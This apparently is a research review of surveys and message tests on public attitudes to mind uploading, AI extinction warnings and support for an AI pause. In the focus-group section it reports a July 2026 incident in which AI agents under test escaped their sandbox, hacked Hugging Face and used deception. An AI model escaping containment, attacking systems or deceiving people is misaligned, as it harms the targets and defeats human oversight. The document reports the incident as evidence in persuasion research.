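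Opinion may have changed since 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the next wave of the main survey, from November and December 2024, and discusses sentient AI and perceived risk but not uploading. The closest available trend is in support for banning the development of sentient AI, which rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in the main 2023 survey and 66 per cent in 2024. This gives no sign that Americans are becoming more accepting of minds in computers, though most respondents were probably not thinking of human minds.

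### Other surveys on immortality and brain chips

A British survey found about as much opposition as AIMS but much less support. In YouGov's 2021 survey of UK adults for Theos, a Christian think tank, 60 per cent rejected "scientific immortality" and 19 per cent favoured it. The phrase is broader than uploading, because a person could also live indefinitely in a biological body if medicine could stop ageing. It also emphasises living for ever, whereas the upload rationale is about getting researchers who think better and faster.

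A question from the Pew Research Center is closer to that aim, although it concerns a different technology. For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Pew asked Americans about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society, 13 per cent thought it would be good, and 31 per cent weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent did not want a chip themselves. One might expect people to find the chips easier to accept than uploading, because the chips would leave a person's body and brain in place.

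The three figures for opposition, 59, 60 and 56 per cent, are less alike than they look because the surveys differed in how many people took neither side. About a fifth of the Theos sample and nearly a third of the Pew sample did so. Among those who took a side, roughly three-quarters in the Theos survey rejected scientific immortality, and four-fifths in the Pew survey thought brain chips would be bad for society. If the AIMS figure already excludes people without an opinion, opposition to uploading was considerably weaker than opposition to either of these. This may be because Americans like uploading more than brain chips, or because AIMS listed several benefits and used an agree-or-disagree format.

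People may also warm to the idea as they spend more time with it. In a storytelling study called *Afterlives*, participants became more favourable to uploading. But they had chosen to take part, so they were probably more curious about it than the average person. A story also gives people more time and more reason to sympathise than a campaign slogan does. The result suggests that some first reactions to uploading are not firmly held, but it can't show how many people in the wider public would change their minds.

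In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton and Lang found that the main benefit members of the public saw was a continued connection to loved ones. People were clearly worried about technology that would augment existing human abilities, and about a wider gap between privileged and disadvantaged people. These views fit poorly with the upload rationale for pausing AI. That rationale does not rely on the connection to loved ones, since an uploaded relative would help with alignment only if they had been a very good computer scientist, and it depends on the enhancement that worried people.

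### How many people hold both views

In the AIMS survey, 63% of people supported the ban and 59% opposed uploading. Those figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of people must hold both views. At most 59% could hold both, if everyone who opposed uploading also supported the ban.

Of the 63 ban supporters, between 22 (35 per cent) and 59 (94 per cent) must oppose uploading. The table shows these two extremes and the case where the two opinions are unrelated. All of its figures are calculations, not survey results.

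| Assumption | Want the ban and oppose uploading | Want the ban only | Oppose uploading only | Neither | Share of ban supporters who oppose uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap | 22 | 41 | 37 | 0 | 35% |
| Opinions unrelated | 37 | 26 | 22 | 15 | 59% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 59 | 4 | 0 | 37 | 94% |

The two topline results don't prove that supporters of the ban dislike uploading. Given those results, the share of supporters who object to uploading could be anywhere from a minority to almost all.

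The calculation does not account for sampling error. If both figures were three points too high, the smallest possible overlap would fall from 22 to 16 per cent, and if both were three points too low, it would rise to 28. The calculation also assumes that both percentages describe the same people. Because the AIMS agreement figures exclude anyone without an opinion on the item, the 63 and 59 per cent may be shares of slightly different groups.

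In the same survey, Pauketat and colleagues repeated YouGov's questions about a milder measure than a ban, "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent of respondents were in favour. By the same arithmetic, between 28 and 59 per cent of people support that pause and oppose uploading. That is between 41 and 86 per cent of the pause's supporters. A six-month pause would be far too short to develop uploading.

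#### Narrowing the range

It would help to know whether the two opinions are correlated. Pauketat and colleagues analysed how the attitudes in the survey, including support for uploading, are related, and found two clusters. In the first, people who saw more existential risk from AI also tended to be more cautious about developing it and to see it as more threatening. These people tended to score lower on the second cluster, which included trust in AI, positive feelings towards it and concern for its treatment. The written account of the results does not place uploading in either cluster.

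Their measure of caution is also a poor proxy for support for a ban on superhuman AI. It averages three items, on banning AI-enhanced humans, robot-human hybrids and sentience in AI, and the first two are about changing humans. If people who scored high on caution also disliked uploading, part of the reason would be that both measures cover human enhancement.

In AIMS, self-described science-fiction fans tended to trust AI more and feel more positive about it, and people with those attitudes tended to see less risk. In separate psychological studies, science-fiction fans were also more likely to approve of uploading. The people most comfortable with uploading may therefore be less worried about AI than average, which would push the overlap above the 37 per cent expected if the opinions were unrelated. This evidence is only suggestive, because when correlations are weak, two attitudes can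 both be more common among science-fiction fans without being related to each other. A person can also love science fiction, trust today's chatbots and still want a ban on superintelligence.

Pauketat and Anthis have published the individual survey responses, so any researcher could count how many people gave both answers and replace the range with a single number.

### Who condemns uploading, and why

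Psychologists have studied what sort of person finds uploading wrong. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran a pilot and three further studies with 952 participants in total. They had no firm theory to test, so they measured many traits and looked for the ones that predicted people's reactions.

Participants read a short story adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that enter his brain and replace his neurons one at a time. As the machines replace each neuron, they copy its function to a computer. When they have copied every neuron, they shut down, and the scientist's body falls limp to the floor. He then wakes up inside the computer.

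After the story, participants used seven-point scales to rate, for example, whether the scientist had been irresponsible, whether his actions should be illegal, and whether people who develop such technology deserve a reward. The researchers averaged the answers into one score, which measured disapproval in the pilot and approval in the next study.

#### Disgust, purity and science fiction

The pilot used 268 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Study 1 used 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland. In both, people who cared more about moral purity condemned the scientist more, and those who liked science fiction more condemned him less.

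The purity score comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard test of what people consider relevant to right and wrong. People score high if they think it matters whether somebody "violated standards of purity and decency", or regard chastity as an important virtue. The science-fiction score comes from twelve statements about how interested people are in the genre and how much of it they consume.

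Each number in the table is the difference in disapproval that goes with scoring one point higher on that trait, after accounting for the other traits in the researchers' final model.

| Trait | US pilot (268 people) | Finnish study (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral purity | 0.25 points more disapproval | 0.23 points more disapproval |
| Interest in science fiction | 0.10 points less | 0.24 points less |
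| Religiosity | 0.11 points more | No separate effect |
| Share of the variation in verdicts explained by the whole model | 20% | 31% |

These effects are modest, but they add up across a scale. In the American pilot, someone with the highest possible purity score would disapprove about 1.5 points more than someone with the lowest score who was equally religious and equally interested in science fiction. That could be the difference between being indifferent to what the scientist did and thinking it was wrong. Most of the variation between people remained unexplained in both studies, so some purity-minded people may not condemn uploading, and some science-fiction fans may not approve of it.

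Laakasuo and colleagues traced the effect of purity to disgust. Across the full set of studies, people with higher sexual disgust sensitivity, who are more easily repelled by sexual acts they find deviant, were more inclined to condemn uploading. Because the story involves injecting foreign objects into the blood, the pilot also measured how vulnerable people feel to infection and how much germs bother them. Neither score predicted disapproval, so people seem to have been repelled by something more abstract than the injection.

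Some influential people have defended this kind of disgust. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to his own disgust in condemning the development of uploading. Someone who objects in this way won't necessarily change their mind on learning that the procedure is safe or would produce better scientists, because their objection isn't about safety or usefulness.

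The link with science fiction is harder to interpret because the researchers measured familiarity with it and approval of uploading at the same time. Stories about uploading might make people more comfortable with it, or people who already like strange technology might seek out such stories. If familiarity does lead to approval, opposition could fall as more people encounter the idea, which would fit what happened in *Afterlives*.

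#### Age, sex and rational thinking

Older people disapproved of mind uploading more. When the researchers considered only age and sex, each additional year of age went with about 0.02 points more condemnation in both countries, or 0.8 points over forty years. This effect disappeared once they took moral values into account. The age difference was largely due to older participants holding different values, such as a stronger concern for purity. Campaigners would still find older people more likely to object.

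In Finland, men's and women's judgments differed by about half a point, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for interest in science fiction. The American pilot showed no clear difference between the sexes. Education didn't predict people's judgments in either country.

The pilot also used scales of thinking style to test whether rational people approve of uploading, because some visible advocates belong to the LessWrong community, which aims to improve human reasoning. People who enjoyed analytical thinking approved slightly more, but this effect disappeared when the model included purity. The researchers suggest that low disgust, rather than more rational thinking, may explain approval. If so, advocates who find uploading obviously sensible may be underestimating how many other people are disgusted by it.

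#### Where the mind goes

In Study 1, the researchers also randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. They had thought people might be more tolerant of an android or a chimpanzee, which have bodies somewhat like ours, but the version people read made no detectable difference. With only about 40 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that people were judging the transfer itself rather than where the mind went.

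To test whether people objected because the scientist more or less kills himself, Laakasuo and colleagues varied whether his body dies in the story, and they ruled this explanation out. People who condemn suicide were actually more accepting of uploading, as were people who are anxious about death. The natural interpretation is that these people see the scientist as having survived. Someone who believed that he had died and that the computer contained only a copy would have less reason to find the story reassuring.

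#### Souls and a life that matters

Laakasuo et al. (2023) followed this up by asking 1,007 people about the afterlife and about existential mattering, the sense that one's own life matters. People who believed in a soul or an afterlife were less likely to morally approve of uploading, as were people with a stronger sense of mattering. Those with both were the least likely to approve.

This makes sense if people see uploading as competing with other ways of coping with death. Someone who expects an afterlife and already finds this life meaningful gains little from a digital substitute and may see it as an intrusion on something sacred, while someone who fears death and expects nothing afterwards has more to gain. Everyone in the study answered at a single point in time, so it cannot establish that the beliefs cause the disapproval.

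The results on religion are less settled. In the 2018 pilot, religious Americans condemned uploading more, even after the researchers accounted for concern for purity. In Finland, religiosity affected people's views only through concern for purity and respect for authority. A campaign for an AI pause in the United States needs religious voters, and the pilot suggests that they have a reason beyond purity to dislike uploading.

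#### Suspicion about who would upload

In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Dolan (2021) reports on a study in which manipulative people, who believe that the ends justify the means, were more likely to endorse uploading. The researchers worried that people with antisocial personalities might be the ones to adopt it.

We can't infer from this what most supporters are like, because a trait can predict support even if few supporters have much of it. But it is relevant to the claim that uploaded humans would be safe because they share other people's basic motives, since that depends on who is uploaded first. If volunteers for uploading were unusually manipulative, choosing researchers from among them would be a poor way to get trustworthy minds, and a project would need to do much more to select people than ask who is willing.

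#### How far the samples represent the public

The psychological studies explain differences between people better than they measure public opinion. Participants in the American pilot study were 32 on average, and the Finnish participants had walked up to a stand in a library, so a disapproval score from either group is a poor guide to what share of a country objects.

Survey results can depend heavily on where the sample comes from. In late 2024 the AIMS researchers gave the same survey to a nationally representative sample and to people from Prolific, another website that pays research participants. The two groups differed significantly on 82 per cent of the items, according to Pauketat and colleagues. The Prolific sample was more liberal and better educated, and 36 per cent of it was non-religious, compared with 22 per cent of the representative sample. Support for a ban on sentient AI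 was 57 per cent among Prolific users and 66 per cent in the representative sample. Adjusting for demographic differences did not reliably close the gaps.

If other paid online samples have the same slant, they probably contain too few of the religious people who object most to uploading. Researchers who tested uploading as a campaign message on such a sample could therefore overestimate its appeal to the wider public.

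### Uploading yourself and uploading for everyone

All of this research presents uploading as a new technology or as a way for a person to survive, not as a way to make AI safe. People might judge the same procedure differently if it had a different purpose, so the research supports only limited conclusions about the upload rationale.

The scientist in the Laakasuo stories acts alone, experiments on himself and mentions no benefit to anyone else. Some participants may have called him irresponsible because of that. They might think better of volunteers in a supervised programme meant to prevent human extinction. People accept many risky or unpleasant procedures, such as organ transplants and vaccine trials, partly because of their purpose.

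On the other hand, people who object out of disgust or a concern for purity may not care about the purpose. The Finnish experiment is weak evidence of this, since people's verdicts hardly depended on where the mind went. But where a mind goes is different from why it is moved, and the study didn't tell participants that the transfer might save lives.

The first AIMS question came closest to the upload rationale when it mentioned enhanced intelligence and a greater ability to improve the world. But it listed these benefits alongside longer life and lower use of resources, and it did not mention any danger from AI. It presented uploading as an improvement on ordinary life, whereas in the upload rationale uploading is meant as an alternative to something much worse.

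The purpose could also create objections that no study has tested. The scientist in the story ends up as one mind in one computer, whereas Salamon imagined operators copying, speeding up and resetting uploaded researchers. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for a man to upload himself could still be horrified that the copies would be treated this way. Americans already show some such concern for much less human minds. In the AIMS supplement, 68 per cent agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, if those models ever become able to suffer.

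## Message tests on AI risk

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction make people see it as more dangerous, and in two studies support for a six-month pause also rose. But when researchers asked Americans which messages about AI would make them take action, extinction ranked last of six themes. The findings are compatible, because people can believe a warning and still care more about issues that affect their lives more directly.

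### How a message test works

In a message test, researchers show people different wordings or arguments and compare their reactions. The best design for measuring persuasion randomly assigns some people to read the message and others to a control group that reads nothing or reads about something else. If both groups are large, and 60 per cent of the people who read a warning about AI support a pause, compared with 50 per cent of the control group, the warning probably caused the difference.

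Many researchers skip the control group and question the same people before and after they see a message. This is cheaper and shows which individuals changed their answers, but people change their answers for other reasons too. Someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants. Others think harder when they are asked the question again. If support rises from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers cannot tell how much of the rise would have happened without the message.

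In a ranking test, participants compare messages and pick the ones they find most and least compelling. The results show which messages participants prefer, but not whether any message changed their minds. A message that persuades most people will still rank last if the others persuade more.

Dial tests work on a much smaller scale. Members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial up when it sounds convincing and down when it doesn't, and a discussion usually follows. Researchers can find the exact sentence where listeners stop being convinced and ask them what was wrong with it. But a focus group is too small to represent the public, and its members hear each other's opinions.

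In all these tests, people look at the message because a researcher asked and usually paid them to. Campaigners have to get people's attention first, so a message that does well in a test can still fail in a campaign.

### Why extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to involve the public in AI risk. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

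Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed a random four of the 18 messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. On average, a respondent saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each message, where zero means that people picked it as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

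Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

The result for mental health doesn't fit the argument very well. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the near harms that raise public concern, along with jobs and relationships, but it was one of the weaker themes in their own test. Much of the weakness comes from a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average still rises only to about zero, so evidently a harm can be close to home without making an effective message.

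The result for weapons of mass destruction also doesn't fit a simple contrast between near and distant harms. Almost no respondent has experienced a catastrophe of this kind, yet the theme did better than inequality and mental health. People may find a disaster easier to take seriously when it involves a familiar weapon and a human culprit. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the scores.

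The summary also overstates how uniform the result was. It describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results the theme ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

#### What a low ranking means

Trippenbach and colleagues' test shows that Americans would rather hear about jobs than extinction, but it can't show whether warnings about extinction, which came last, persuade people. Respondents had to reject one message in every set of four, even if they found all four convincing. There was also no control group, and nobody answered questions about AI both before and after reading the messages.

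The test also relied on people's predictions about what would make them act, which can be wrong. Jobs came first among the themes tested for getting people to sign petitions, but participants in the team's focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They cared deeply about jobs, but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction might be a poor subject for a campaign:

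- People avoid reminders of death. When they can't, they tend to become defensive and hold on to the views they already have.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Research on other subjects supports each of these, but the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they affect reactions to AI risk.

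The evidence on public attention is less conclusive. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, despite open letters and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports about people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Search data can't show why people searched, and search volume swings with the news. Still, the low interest in "AI extinction" matters because even a very persuasive argument is of little use if hardly anybody reads it.

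Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might not produce support for a pause. Someone who signs a petition because they fear for their job may want retraining or limits on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over near-term harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They accept that the process could stall at something like age restrictions on chatbots. None of these measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which MIRI wants to prevent.

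### Evidence that warnings about extinction persuade

Randomised experiments show that reading about extinction affects people's beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined this effect partly to test critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They published their hypotheses and plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

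Participants in three groups saw five headlines with short summaries. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about present harms and the third's about benefits. A control group saw nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of whether AI could cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step and the rest not changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise is smaller in proportion to the scale and could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

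Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In one experiment, people who read the existential headlines expected present harms to have a somewhat smaller impact, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. This agrees with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, because the warning made extinction seem more plausible but did not make it people's main concern.

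#### An experiment on support for a pause

People can think AI is more dangerous without wanting to pause it, so the most relevant experiment is one that asked about a pause directly. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the risks, one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

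The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers gave the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article mostly reduced the share of people who dismissed the risk completely.

It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Johanna's question included a short summary of different opinions about the pause, so the warning worked even on people who had heard that others disagreed. Support for the pause was more likely among readers who felt more afraid and less likely among those who felt more hopeful.

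All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were too small to be sure of. People supported regulation more if they thought it would be effective, and the hopeful article gave them more reason to think so. It also seemed more credible than the frightening one.

The role of emotions is less certain than the effect of the articles, because Johanna could randomly assign only the articles, not the feelings. People who already wanted a pause may have been more easily frightened. Each tone also had only one article, so another difference between the texts could explain part of the results. Johanna advises caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose between statistical methods. The experiment makes it likely that a frightening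 safety message raises support for a pause, but it needs repeating with several articles of each kind.

#### Early tests by the Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, ran some of the first tests. It showed ten videos and articles to 500 Americans and Dutch people, with 50 people per item (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the material. The average rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

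Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After the message, an average of 40 per cent either moved AI up the list or mentioned it for the first time. The researchers treated everyone else as showing no effect, including anyone who had moved AI down, so this figure counts only increases in concern. The average estimate doesn't have this problem, because any decreases would have lowered it.

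In April 2023 the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, including Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* compares the results.

| What people read or watched | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 points | 1.5 |
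| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, a second article, on uncontrollable AI | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI pioneer's warning | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The most uncompromising article had the largest effect on people's estimates, so bluntness did not stop it from persuading these readers. With only 50 people per item, a repeat of the test could easily produce a different order. The researchers suggest that trust in the outlet matters, because more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in the more effective outlets and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. But the Fox items also had different content, and the two *Time* pieces had very different effects on people's estimates.

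The researchers also asked 300 people whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that, on average, 24 per cent answered yes, 37 per cent maybe and 39 per cent no before seeing any message. Afterwards, 39 per cent answered yes, 34 per cent maybe and 27 per cent no. Support for a government ban on such training, if the laboratories did not pause quickly, rose from 22 to 35 per cent.

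These starting figures are much lower than the 51 to 61 per cent that pollsters found that spring, probably because people could answer "maybe". The "yes" share afterwards was highest, at 54 per cent, for the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued directly for a pause. It fell after one of the Fox News items. A warning may increase support for a pause more if it explains why a pause would help, but this is uncertain because the groups were small and there was no control group.

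#### A darker view of AI, but not clearly of losing control

In a more recent paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example as thinking or making decisions, changes what people believe about it. Between January and May 2026, they randomly gave American participants one of five reading packets and asked for their views before and after reading. Four packets explained AI systems neutrally, with or without human terms. The fifth, which they called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

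The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing afterward. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their opinion of AI's effect had changed than if it hadn't, compared with 37 times for their faith in safety testing.

The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the safety rationale. The evidence favoured little or no change in their belief that AI will replace human workers. The packet clearly gave people a darker view of AI in general, but it is uncertain whether it convinced them of the specific danger MIRI warns about.

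Although the study used random assignment, in this part Hou and colleagues only compared people's answers before and after they read the Doomsday packet. The questions on losing control and on safety testing also changed between the two times, which could explain part of any difference in the answers. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, because people answered the same question both times.

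In the other four packets, human terms made little difference to people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. Similarly, in a ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues, the theme of a message mattered more than the tactic used to present it.

### Making the danger believable

Many people who reject warnings about extinction from AI doubt that AI could cause it, or think other problems are more urgent. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with it and why.

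About 31 per cent disagreed. Of these, 36 per cent wrote that other problems were more important, 23 per cent that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent that AI was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent thought humans would keep AI under control, and 3 per cent dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some gave more than one reason.

This is a weak design for finding out how to persuade people. The researchers didn't show anyone a counter-argument, so they couldn't see whether answering an objection would change minds. People may also make up reasons for a view they hold on other grounds. The statement invited the most common objection by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger can disagree with the comparison and still want AI companies to slow down. But the objection that AI is not yet a threat suggests that recent incidents might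 help persuade people, because they are more direct evidence against it than predictions are.

#### Company heads and the Hugging Face incident

The research firm Engagious tried both kinds of evidence in two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, to find a convincing case for safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers both rounds, which were held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

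In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have been more suspicious of the three men or their motives, since it is odd to warn that a product could be catastrophic while continuing to build it.

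For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a news story. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The script explained in simple terms how the AI had escaped, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had seemed like conjecture or fearmongering in the first round now seemed real.

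This is the clearest sign so far that an actual incident can make the safety rationale more believable, but it isn't experimental evidence, because Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to hear one version of the script or the other. Engagious also changed other parts of the script at the same time, and opinion may have shifted between the rounds. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which led participants to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. That acknowledgement might by itself have made some sceptics more receptive. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and it doesn't name a client or funder.

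The incident is also not enough to prove MIRI's argument. A person can be horrified that an AI system hacked a company and still doubt that a future system could kill everyone. Some of the story's effect probably came from surprise, so it may have less effect on people who have since heard about it in the news.

Engagious recommends that campaigners begin with present problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then describe the Hugging Face incident. They would next cover catastrophic misuse of AI by humans and the danger from AI acting by itself, and end with proposals for regulation. This order would include the near-term harms that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using, while keeping the catastrophic ones. However, Engagious did not test the same material in a different order, so the advice rests on the firm's judgment.

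#### Losing skills, losing humanity and living longer

Participants in the first round were not very worried by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. They did worry about its effect on children's education and development. Engagious replaced the claim with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals. Users can judge from experience whether they feel less intelligent, but "dehumanizing" is vague enough to cover many complaints, from talking to a chatbot instead of a person to losing a job to a machine. The score doesn't show which complaints participants had in mind.

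Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against the case for safety rules, and it did badly. Participants did not believe many of its claims about miraculous improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

Opponents of a pause may struggle to win people over by promising miracles, because participants didn't believe such promises. That doesn't necessarily mean they didn't want the benefits. A more modest claim about a medical advance that has already happened might work better, just as the Hugging Face story worked better than predictions of disaster.

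### Who changes their mind

People who know little about the subject seem to be the easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counter-arguments to him in a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the same questions at the start and end of the event.

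Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate was 50.5 per cent the first time and 56.9 per cent the second. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

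We cannot infer from these results how the public would respond. The participants chose to attend a talk on human extinction, and 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. One of the researchers was also the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. The pattern among newcomers is plausible, since they had the most to learn, but 15 people are too few to measure it well.

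Women and older people may also be more receptive. Otto reports that in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, women's estimates of extinction risk rose 4.3 points more than men's. In Johanna's experiment, women and older people were more supportive of a pause overall, but this doesn't show that the articles changed their views more than other people's. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.

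The evidence on conservatives is thinner, partly because many of these studies recruited people through Prolific, whose users lean left. In a comment on Otto's summary, Peter Wildeford put the share of Prolific users who had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump at 74 per cent. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures on a pause come from a Prolific sample. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples by ideology, so their finding that warnings raise perceived risk is less likely to hold only for liberals.

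In the Seismic test, Trump voters responded better than most to messages about weapons of mass destruction. In the Engagious groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of advanced chips, and some of the men objected that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which MIRI also wants. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

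The messenger may matter as much as the wording for some of these groups. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, voters saw quotations about AI from well-known people with the names removed. This is a good way to compare arguments, but a campaign that chose its best quotation this way could still lose conservatives by attributing it to Altman.

### How far a warning moves people

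A single warning typically changes the views of a minority of people, and only modestly. At Harvard, 61 per cent of the audience gave the same estimate of the risk before and after an hour of argument. In the randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the average shift was about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale. The Existential Risk Observatory found a larger change, a 15-point rise in support for a pause, but it used the weaker before-and-after design, and the figure probably exaggerates the effect.

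The AI Policy Institute compared the same ban with different alternatives and showed that changing the question can matter as much as making an argument. A campaigner who convinces people that AI is dangerous could lose most of the resulting support for a pause if an opponent then offers strict regulation.

This is a particular problem for a pause because people don't need to fear extinction to support regulation. In the first round of the Engagious tests, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but not a pause. In Johanna's experiment, too, the hopeful article raised support for regulation at least as much as the frightening one, but the frightening one raised support for a pause the most. In Noah Wilson's pilot study,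 56 per cent of people became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Some of them may also have wanted a pause, but support for regulation doesn't imply support for a pause.

A campaigner who wants safety testing could therefore talk mostly about jobs and children and leave out extinction. Someone who wants a pause probably has to convince people that the danger is grave, because stopping a technology is more drastic than regulating it. So the low ranking of extinction messages is a bigger problem for MIRI than for groups with milder demands, although the Hugging Face story may offer one way around it.

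It is also unclear how long these effects last. Most of the researchers asked people for their views within minutes of showing them the message. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its own participants. None of these tests included a warning followed by an opponent's reply, which voters would hear in a real campaign. Kestin's questions to Soares came closest, and the self-described experts in that audience were the only group in which nobody became more worried.

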